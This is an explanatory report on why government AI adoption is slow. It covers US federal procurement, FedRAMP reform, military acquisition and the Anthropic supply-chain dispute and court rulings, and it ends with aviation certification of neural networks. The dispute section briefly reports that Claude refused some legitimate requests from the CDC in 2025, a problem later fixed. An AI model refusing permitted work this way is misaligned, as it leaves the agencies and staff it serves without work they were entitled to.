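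Staff then have to start using the service. Lambert says many federal employees don't know which tools their agency has approved, and some worry that saving time will make their jobs look unnecessary.

| Step | Reported time | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About a year for new money, none if existing funds cover it | Market research, writing requirements |
| Solicitation and award | Up to two years for a new contract (GAO) | The supplier's FedRAMP review |
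| FedRAMP review | Over a year in late 2024 (FedRAMP) | Any earlier step, or the supplier can finish it beforehand |
| Authorisation to operate | Months (FedScoop) | Much of the paperwork can start before the award |
| Rollout | No fixed end, since OMB expects agencies to keep testing | Training can start during the security review |

Most of these times come from people describing slow cases, and some steps overlap, so adding the times up would exaggerate the typical delay. The overlap also affects which reforms are worth making.

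Suppose the agency already has the money. A new contract takes 24 months, while an order under a contract that another agency has already negotiated takes 2. FedRAMP takes 15 months under the old process and 2 under a faster one, and the supplier starts it on the day the agency starts buying. The agency's own authorisation takes another 4 months once both are finished. (Only the 24 months comes directly from GAO; the other numbers are illustrative.)

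| | Slow FedRAMP review | Fast FedRAMP review |
|---|---|---|
| New contract | 28 months | 28 months |
| Order under an existing contract | 19 months | 6 months |

Speeding up FedRAMP alone saves no time, because the agency is still waiting for its contract. Only using an existing contract saves 9 months, and doing both saves 22. The government has tried both measures.

### Buying from a contract that already exists

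In April 2025, OMB issued memoranda on how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22). M-25-22 directs agencies to involve technical, legal and security staff early, and encourages them to describe the result they want rather than how the supplier must do the work. It also adds work, because contracts have to cover data rights, privacy and the risk of dependence on one supplier, and agencies should test a product before awarding the contract. M-26-05, issued in January 2026, calls for a risk-based approach to adopting technology. Lambert thinks it gives chief information officers the political cover to approve limited uses sooner, but he still sees long review cycles.

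The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole government, tried to reduce the contract delay. Under its OneGov strategy, also from April 2025, GSA negotiates prices and terms once for every agency. It reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that August, and some licences cost as little as $1, according to Lambert. GSA also runs USAi, a platform that offers agencies several companies' models in one place. By Lambert's count, 43 agencies have signed up.

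That is fast for a government, but sign-ups measure access, not use. GSA told GAO that it wanted to pay for USAi by usage rather than by licence because it didn't expect most employees to use it extensively.

Using an existing contract can also limit what an agency can require of its supplier. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. It couldn't meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it used an existing one. FEMA then found that it couldn't require the supplier to do testing after the award, because the contract's terms didn't provide for it.

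### What FedRAMP has speeded up

Under the traditional FedRAMP process, known as Rev5, a supplier assembled hundreds or thousands of pages about its security and paid an outside assessor to check them. It also needed an agency to sponsor it by granting the first authorisation. In FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), FedRAMP's security director, Nicole Thompson, calls sponsorship a barrier for many suppliers because the first agency had to take on so much work.

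FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, no longer requires an agency sponsor and replaces much of the written documentation with measurable security indicators. For example, a supplier provides system data on its security updates that software can check repeatedly, rather than a description of how it installs them. FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) reports that the programme aims to automate checks on more than 80% of requirements and that pilot participants obtained authorisation in under two months.

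FedRAMP initially authorised 12 of 26 submissions in the first 20x pilot and 8 of 14 in the second, which started late because of a government shutdown. It opened 20x to suppliers generally in August 2026. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported in November that the AI search company Perplexity had become the first to earn a full certification (FedRAMP's new term for authorisation) at Class C, the most common level and roughly equivalent to the old "moderate". ChatGPT already had a Class C certification from the pilot, and nearly 100 products had started the process. The first full certification of any kind, at the entry level, had come more than 17 months after 20x was announced, about as long as it took to get through the older, slower process.

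The most widely repeated result comes from GSA (2025), which said in August 2025 that it had cut authorisation time from more than a year on average to about five weeks, and credited its modernisation, including 20x. By then FedRAMP had completed 114 authorisations in the fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total, but the 20x pilot had just produced its first four. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from handling the old process better. FedRAMP (2025) described the five weeks more narrowly, as the typical review time for packages that agencies had submitted. That excludes the months or years a supplier spent preparing the package and looking for a sponsor.

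Even so, clearing the queue was a real gain. FedRAMP finished the year with 144 authorisations and no backlog. AI suppliers may have gained more than most, because GSA moved their services to the front of the queue that August (GSA, 2025).

It is much harder to tell whether agencies started using AI sooner as a result. In May 2026 most agencies hadn't yet reviewed a 20x package, and FedTech reported that many weren't sure what to do with one. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely but admits it lacks the data to show this. In July it stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse an existing authorisation, according to its changelog. Those figures would have been the best public test of whether reviewing a service once saves other agencies from having to review it themselves.

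Once the pension agency has bought access to a service, later improvements should reach it faster. Most of the contracts GAO examined were for services that the supplier keeps running and updating. If the supplier adds a new model to a service the agency has already authorised, the agency may not need a new contract or a full new review. A procurement that takes two years would then delay the agency's first use by two years but not keep it permanently two years behind. Agencies that build their own chatbots to avoid procurement can end up worse off. Lambert says many of these chatbots still run on older models long after people outside government have moved to newer ones.

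### What GAO found

GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases by four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed officials at a fifth agency. The sample wasn't random, so it can't show how common a problem is across government. But officials at all five agencies named the same six difficulties: finding experts, protecting data and intellectual property, slow timetables, defining requirements, testing, and working out the cost.

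The shortage of experts makes several of the other obstacles worse. VA officials buying AI to help assess benefit claims struggled to decide how to compare the bids because they had too few people who understood the technology. Officials buying AI to detect cyberattacks said the shortage had delayed their work. Speeding up FedRAMP would not help with either problem.

Officials also found prices hard to predict. The Army turned down one proposal with licence fees of more than $500 million a year. Other buyers budgeted for training a model but forgot the cost of the computers needed to keep running it.

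None of the four buyers systematically recorded what it had learned, which seems the easiest problem to fix. VA had bought an AI system to look for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers, and retired it in January 2023 because it wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the cost. VA had several other AI projects on suicide prevention, but nobody wrote down what had gone wrong with this one. FEMA staff found that a system for judging disaster damage from aerial photographs confused different types of home. They told the supplier but didn't document the problem for colleagues elsewhere who might use the same contract.

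OMB had already told agencies to share such knowledge through a GSA website, but the four agencies said their own policies didn't require them to collect it. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to change those policies. Until they do, each new buyer has to work out the same contract clauses from scratch, which takes time without improving safety.

### Five times as many listed uses

The number of federal AI projects has grown despite slow purchasing. Agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, and the combined list grew from about 700 entries in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025. A few large agencies account for much of the increase.

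Like other counts of adopters, the inventories don't measure how heavily anyone uses AI. An agency can also add entries by splitting one project into several or by listing software it has had for years. In GAO's sample, the number of projects tracked actual use only loosely. VA's suicide-prevention system never entered production, and FEMA had retired both of its projects by February 2026. Agency leaders also told GAO about a recent use that wasn't in the public inventory. So the growth is good evidence that agencies are trying AI in more places, but not that it has changed much of their work.

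Britain has a similar gap between trying AI and depending on it. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for only one or two purposes. Seventy per cent said a lack of skills was a barrier. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), found few examples of successful adoption at scale and no systematic way of collecting lessons from pilots. About half of the digital and data jobs in the civil service's 2024 recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled.

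These figures are old by the standards of AI, and the British government has since pushed adoption harder. But British auditors found the same shortage of skills and the same failure to learn from pilots, even though Britain has its own procurement law and doesn't use FedRAMP. That makes it less likely that simplifying American paperwork would be enough.

### What the rules are for

The best argument for careful review is the approval of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud suite for sensitive government data, though the case is also embarrassing for the reviewers. ProPublica investigated the approval using internal records and interviews.

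The Justice Department authorised and deployed Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, and the authorisation package reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft's answers came months apart, and reviewers considered them incomplete. In October 2023 FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. In 2024 a new team managed to review only two of the product's many services and found fundamental problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks, largely because so many agencies already used it.

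Microsoft says that it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP wanted diagrams for which FedRAMP had no standard. GSA says FedRAMP has strengthened its oversight since 2020.

The review lasted four years and eight months, but by October 2023 FedRAMP had recorded only 480 hours of review time, equivalent to 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. Most of the remaining time went to waiting and arguing. Agencies were free to use the product throughout, so the delay gave them very little protection and made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse authorization at the end.

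A delay can improve safety if someone uses the time to learn about the product and can still reject it afterwards. VA's experience with the suicide-prevention system roughly meets that standard, because officials decided against the system before it went into production. Testing a product on data its supplier hasn't seen, as OMB recommends, would also meet it. Waiting for a reviewer or searching for a sponsor doesn't. VA contract awards that take two years are harder to judge. Market research and formal approval can prevent favouritism and bad deals, but presumably nobody is working on the contract for some of that time.

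The same standard raises doubts about recent savings. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while approving services at a record rate. Former staff told ProPublica that it has become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replies that FedRAMP's job is to see that agencies have enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. But agencies often lack the people to make that judgement, so they rely on outside assessors whom the suppliers choose and pay. Two such firms privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed about GCC High, according to a former reviewer. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. Automated checks under 20x might catch more problems than reviewing thousands of pages of prose did, but nobody has yet published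 a comparison.

Cheap licences can also make it harder for an agency to leave a supplier. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares the AI price agreements of 2025 with Microsoft's offer of "free" security upgrades after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and warns that such offers are never really free. A $1 licence costs the pension agency almost nothing in the first year. By the third, its staff may have built hundreds of templates and habits around the product, and the supplier can charge more because switching would be expensive. A GSA official gave GAO another reason for caution, comparing today's AI market with the search engines of the early 2000s. An agency that had committed to AltaVista then would have regretted it when Google took over.

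FedRAMP's new entry level, Class A, is meant to let agencies start using a service before its security has been fully reviewed. A supplier can apply with a security report of the kind it may already have for private customers. Once a federal agency uses the service, the supplier has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class, according to FedRAMP (2026). But the supplier only has to begin the move in that time, and Microsoft had begun the FedRAMP review of GCC High in 2020. If FedRAMP won't remove a popular product whose supplier never finishes the move, it will repeat the mistake it made with GCC High.

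## Military procurement and disputes with suppliers

An army that wants an AI service faces most of the pension agency's delays and several of its own. It has to plan its spending further ahead, run some software on networks with no internet connection, and test whether weapons still work when an enemy tries to fool them. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has both money and enthusiasm, so its experience shows how far orders from the top can shorten delays. In January 2026 its leaders told staff to get new commercial models into use within 30 days of release. Seven weeks later they banned a supplier whose models the department was already using for classified work.

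### Why armed forces buy late

The military services normally settle their spending plans in the summer, more than a year before the fiscal year starts. Suppose an air force unit decides in March 2026 that it needs an AI tool for planning maintenance. If the tool gets into that summer's plan, the money can arrive in October 2027, 19 months later. If the unit decides in September instead, it has missed the plan and has to wait 25 months, until October 2028. Congress also often passes budgets late, and the stopgap laws that keep the government running generally bar new programmes.

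Traditionally, officials had to write down what a large new system must do, and get other officials to agree, before anyone could buy it. This works reasonably well for a ship, but for AI it can mean describing a product that doesn't exist yet. An office that wrote requirements for a document search tool in 2021 would have specified how accurately it should search, and probably wouldn't have asked for a model that could also draft replies. A supplier that later offers such a model may have to wait while officials rewrite the requirement.

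Even a successful prototype can stall before the military buys it in quantity. Research money usually pays for the prototype, but buying in quantity takes money from another part of the budget. Someone has to request that money long before it arrives, when nobody may yet know whether the prototype will work. Defence officials call the resulting gap the "valley of death", because a small company can run out of cash while it waits.

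Testing takes longer for weapons than for office software. The US Defense Department can give staff a chatbot and fix problems as they report them, but it can't do that with a system that picks targets. Testing one requires firing ranges, aircraft and people to play a cunning enemy. Under a directive revised in 2023, some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development starts and again before troops receive them.

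Classified networks cause a different delay. Top Secret networks are physically separate from the internet, so a supplier has to install its model in a secure data centre and find staff with security clearances to run it. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its Top Secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before it received clearance to support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company can prepare its product while the government vets it, so the two delays may total less than three years.

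Some of the checking must be repeated for every new model. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it trains a new one to replace it. Cloud providers and the department then test the replacement's security and evaluate its answers before anyone approves it for operations.

The faster AI improves, the further a fixed delay leaves users behind. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every six months, users who get every model 18 months late can hand over tasks only an eighth as long as the newest models could handle. With a 30-day delay, the tasks are about 11% shorter.

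### Ordering the department to hurry

Congress lets the Defense Department sign "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary acquisition rules. They suit technology companies that don't want to adopt the government's accounting rules. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement of this kind, worth up to $200 million, to bring its AI into the department's work.

The department also changed its ordinary process. In August 2025 it began abolishing the joint system for approving requirements. In November the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced that new executives would each run a portfolio of related programmes, and he told buyers to prefer commercial products. These executives can more easily drop a failing project and back a better one. But Congress still decides how much goes into each line of the budget, so Hegseth couldn't end the wait for new money by himself.

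Hegseth's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, was meant to reduce the remaining delays. He told the department's chief AI office to arrange with suppliers to have their latest models ready for use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing models. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. Anyone who refused the AI office's request for data had seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth accepted that this carried risks, but thought moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend.

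There were reasons to doubt that the department would carry out the whole strategy. It was the department's third AI strategy in about four years, according to Forecast International. Hegseth also set no deadline for getting the 30-day arrangement working.

The best public evidence on the deadline comes from GenAI.mil, a portal through which Hegseth wanted to offer leading models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Google's Gemini was already available in mid-January, and xAI's Grok was supposed to follow that month (Student News Daily, *Supercharging Innovation at the War Department*, 2026). Grok did not join until 31 August, along with ChatGPT (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

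Any version of Grok or ChatGPT that came out that spring therefore reached the portal's users well over 30 days later. The department may have done better with updates to Gemini, since it had already approved Google as a supplier. Gemini spread quickly while Grok stalled under the same strategy and on the same portal, which suggests that adding a new supplier was harder than Hegseth expected. Gemini's spread shows only that staff could use it. Measurements of actual use and its effect on missions, which the strategy also called for, would be a better test.

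### What Anthropic and the department wanted

Disputes with suppliers had caused much longer delays before. In October 2019 the department chose Microsoft for JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, claiming that President Trump had improperly influenced the choice, which the department denied. A judge stopped the work in February 2020. In July 2021, almost two years after choosing Microsoft, the department cancelled the contract because the contract no longer met its needs, and it had to start again.

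The dispute with Anthropic was about a product the department already used. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic relied entirely on the contract to enforce these limits, because it couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to block uses that broke them.

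In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted a new clause letting it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Hegseth's strategy made the disagreement harder to settle in January, because he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. He also told staff in the strategy to bring in new models faster, but the contract requirement ruled out any supplier that wouldn't accept the clause.

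Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it couldn't accept limits on these uses.

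The department's main concern was who decides how the military uses Claude. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

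The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either of the two prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were mostly arguing about the future. Thayer (2026) gives the most reasonable version of the department's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military can't plan around an essential product if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses of it.

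One small incident partly supports this worry. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected bad intentions.

### The ban and the two lawsuits

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats treated the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

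Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He formalised the supply chain designation on 3 March, and two days later the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

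Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster. GSA took it off its USAi platform immediately, and the Treasury removed it by the end of the following week. A contractor working for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model. A pension agency that had spent two years buying access to Claude could have lost it over a weekend.

The department had issued its designation under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

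| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | Suspended the government's orders, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department by 2–1, 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism | Claude's restrictions gave the department reasonable grounds for concern |
| Practical effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business | Lets the department remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defence work |

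Lin, the U.S. district judge in the San Francisco case, found the department's explanation hard to believe. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to a deployed model, the government instead cited the risk that it might supply a tampered update. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin emphasised that the department could choose any supplier it liked but couldn't punish one for speaking out.

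The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the military's judgement. In April it had refused to suspend the designation because it didn't want judges managing how the department obtained vital AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear future restrictions that would block legitimate military work. The law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly isn't the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals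 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Katsas has a point that buyers must place some trust in the people who train future models, because no set of tests can show every unusual order a model might refuse. But that applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The obvious difference was that Anthropic had told the department what it wouldn't allow. If a supplier can be banned for being open about its limits, other suppliers have a reason to disclose less about theirs.

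In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

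Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His complaint was much broader than the one in the San Francisco court papers, where only the two restrictions remained in dispute.

### What the ban slowed down

An order can delay the military's use of an AI model more reliably than it can speed it up. One official with enough authority can ban a model, but approving one requires many people to finish their work, including budget officials, security staff and testers. Hegseth could waive his department's own rules to get models approved faster, but he couldn't change the budget calendar or make a test finish early.

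Removing Claude still took longer than the original 180 days, which ran out on 1 September, though the lawsuits may explain some of the delay. On 11 September, officials expected to have moved all classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The military had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Seven months is quick for replacing a supplier whose vetting took 18 months, but some of the people doing that work would presumably otherwise have been putting AI to new uses.

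Contractors had to do similar work. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced cancelled contracts and had to re-engineer products that relied on Claude. They also feared that the government could do the same to them without warning. A company deciding whether to spend 18 months on a clearance now has to consider how quickly it could then lose the customer. But a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" from the start may find it easier to sell to the department than before.

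Federal agencies continued to want Anthropic's best model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports. But in June other agencies were still waiting for the White House to tell them what they could do, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. Lin had suspended the ban more than two months earlier, so uncertainty about what the government wanted was apparently enough to hold them back.

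By December, vetted public-sector cybersecurity teams could access Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud for government customers, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The consultancy Booz Allen said one of its analysts had used an earlier version to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. If that is typical, it helps explain why officials allowed the use of Mythos while fighting its maker in court. It also fits Amodei's claim that buyers find shortcuts for a product they want badly enough.

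Anthropic told Lin that the full ban would cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Losses that large could have reduced the number of chips it could afford for research. But Lin issued an injunction within a month, and in November Anthropic went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. We therefore can't tell from this dispute how much a government could slow a laboratory by cutting off its customers, because the courts blocked the most expensive part of the ban before it had much time to work.

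## Certification of aircraft, medical, road and other high-risk systems

Makers of aircraft equipment and many medical devices need a regulator's approval before they can sell their products, because a failure can cause harm that can't be undone, such as a plane crash. If the pension agency's new software underpays someone, the agency can make up the difference the next month. Certification is a finding by a regulator, or by a body it accredits, that a product meets a required standard. For these products, it is mainly about whether they work safely, while security authorisation mostly deals with attackers and stolen data.

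Many certification rules were written for products that stay the same. Engineers specify what the product must do, build it and show that it meets the specification, and the certificate covers that version. This process works poorly for a learned model. The model's behaviour comes from training data, so no line of code makes it recognise a runway. Its makers may also want to retrain it every few months, and each retraining produces a model that the old tests didn't cover.

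### From a written requirement to a line of code

Airborne software normally has to follow the DO-178C standard, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. Developers turn the aircraft's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into detailed ones, and then into code. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists seven objectives for the high-level requirements alone, including that they are accurate, consistent and verifiable.

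Developers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Suppose the software must warn the pilot if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its wheels are up. A test with the aircraft low and the wheels up runs the line that gives the warning. A second test, with the aircraft high and the wheels still up, shows that the software can stay silent. Adding a third, with the aircraft low and the wheels down, shows that each condition can change the result by itself. If no test runs a piece of code, the developers have missed a test or a requirement, or the code shouldn't be there.

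DO-178C requires more of this testing when a failure would have worse consequences. The last column shows which levels the aviation industry's draft standard for learned models covers.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code coverage required | In the draft standard for learned models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition changes the result by itself | No |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision goes both ways | No |
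| C | Major | Every statement runs | Yes |
| D | Minor | None | Yes |

(A fifth level, E, is for software whose failure has no effect on safety.)

Both checks fail for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), explain that engineers can't link any particular weight to a requirement because people can't interpret the weights, which are the numbers the network learns in training. Every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about what the network will do with the next image.

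Neural networks are hard to certify for aircraft because nobody wrote down in advance what the answer should be for every image a network might see. People sometimes blame randomness instead. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C assumes the same input always gives the same output, and that a neural network doesn't satisfy this assumption. Bezzecchi and colleagues disagree, and I think they are right about the networks aircraft makers want to certify, whose weights no longer change. Such a network can give the same answer to the same image every time.

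### Why nobody can just test for long enough

An obvious alternative is to ignore the network's insides and count its failures. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 - p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a system failing at rate p would get through all of them no more than 5% of the time:

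(1 - p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly -3, and ln(1 - p) is close to -p when p is small. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, the exact answer is 299 trials and the approximation gives 300.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 decisions | 3,000 decisions | A set of recorded cases |
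| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph for 12.5 years |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each for 1,000 years |

The road figure is the American death rate for 2013, and the aviation figure is the usual limit for a catastrophic failure on an airliner. A single failure makes the test longer, so a driverless fleet with one death during testing would need to drive about 4.7/p miles, or 435 million, to support the same claim.

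*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI statistically, and treats the aircraft software standard DO-178 as proof that complex systems can meet verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds. That comparison is misleading, because developers don't measure a failure rate for conventional aircraft software. They can't run the 3 billion hours of testing that would require, so regulators instead accept evidence that the code traces to its requirements and that tests cover it. A learned model needs a new substitute for that testing. Statistical certification is much more practical for uses such as sorting job applications, where a regulator might accept 3,000 test cases.

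### Getting by with fewer tests

Simulation helps most when engineers know which situations are dangerous. Suppose one kind of near-collision happens once in 10,000 flight hours. To keep the resulting accidents below one per billion flight hours, the system may fail in no more than 1 in 100,000 of these encounters. Engineers can test that with 300,000 simulated encounters instead of 3 billion hours of flying. But the simulator has to be realistic, and someone has to think of the situation first. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (2026) lists rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data among the conditions that may affect a model's behaviour, and a simulator's designers could easily leave out some combination of them.

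A certified backup can reduce the testing burden even more. Suppose a learned landing system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a conventional program fails to catch 1 in 100,000 of those errors. If the two fail independently, the combined system makes a dangerous error once in a billion hours. Engineers then need only about 30,000 failure-free hours to test the learned part, and they can certify the backup in the usual way.

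The weak point is the assumption that the learned system and its backup fail independently. If 1% of the learned system's errors happen in fog that also blinds the backup, the combined failure rate is at least one in a million hours, a thousand times too high. A second neural network trained on the same images would be an even worse backup, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

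Regulators don't give automatic credit for this kind of design. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA won't lower the level of a learned component just because it sits inside a larger system. EASA (2026) also warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. A pilot who has watched a system work perfectly for 2,000 hours may not be ready to take over immediately.

### What aviation regulators accept so far

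The FAA has started with individual products. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, asked it to consider a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, and its level is D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its training data, its test results and the conditions in which it should work. The FAA then agreed on how the company could show that the network meets the rules, and recorded the agreement in an issue paper. This is progress, but the agreement only settles what evidence is needed for one modest tool, and how many airlines will install it is still unknown.

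The FAA accepts that it cannot rely on traditional design assurance for machine learning. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts of any kind on 28 September 2026, so applicants still depend on case-by-case agreements. Congress is considering a bill that would require the FAA to plan improvements to its issue-paper process, but the bill is aimed at new kinds of aircraft such as electric air taxis, according to Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026). Certifying an unfamiliar aircraft takes years even without a neural network, and none of these new kinds had a type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design, by December 2025.

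EASA published its first proposed AI rules, which are general, in November 2025 and took public comments until March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), it still had to respond to the comments in September, and a second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. Its latest draft guidance, from June, also covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present. But Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA would at first accept only models trained in advance on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B.

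The industry's own standard has the same limits. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work on it in 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, according to the two bodies' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.

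Publication may not settle the matter, because the FAA worries that the standard concentrates on how developers build a model instead of how the finished model behaves. It wants figures for properties such as the model's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. If the FAA and EASA keep asking for different evidence, manufacturers will have to prepare both sets. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, say the extra cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They have an interest in saying so, but a small maker of cockpit instruments could easily be unable to afford two approvals.

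In December 2021, the Swiss company Daedalean applied for approval of a camera system that spots other aircraft, which it planned to have certified at level C in 2023. Warwick later reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that certification was expected by early 2025. The company had also planned to reach level B in 2024 with a system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. Start-ups often miss their own deadlines, so the regulator may not be responsible for all of the delay, but Daedalean could not have met the level B target because no level B standard existed.

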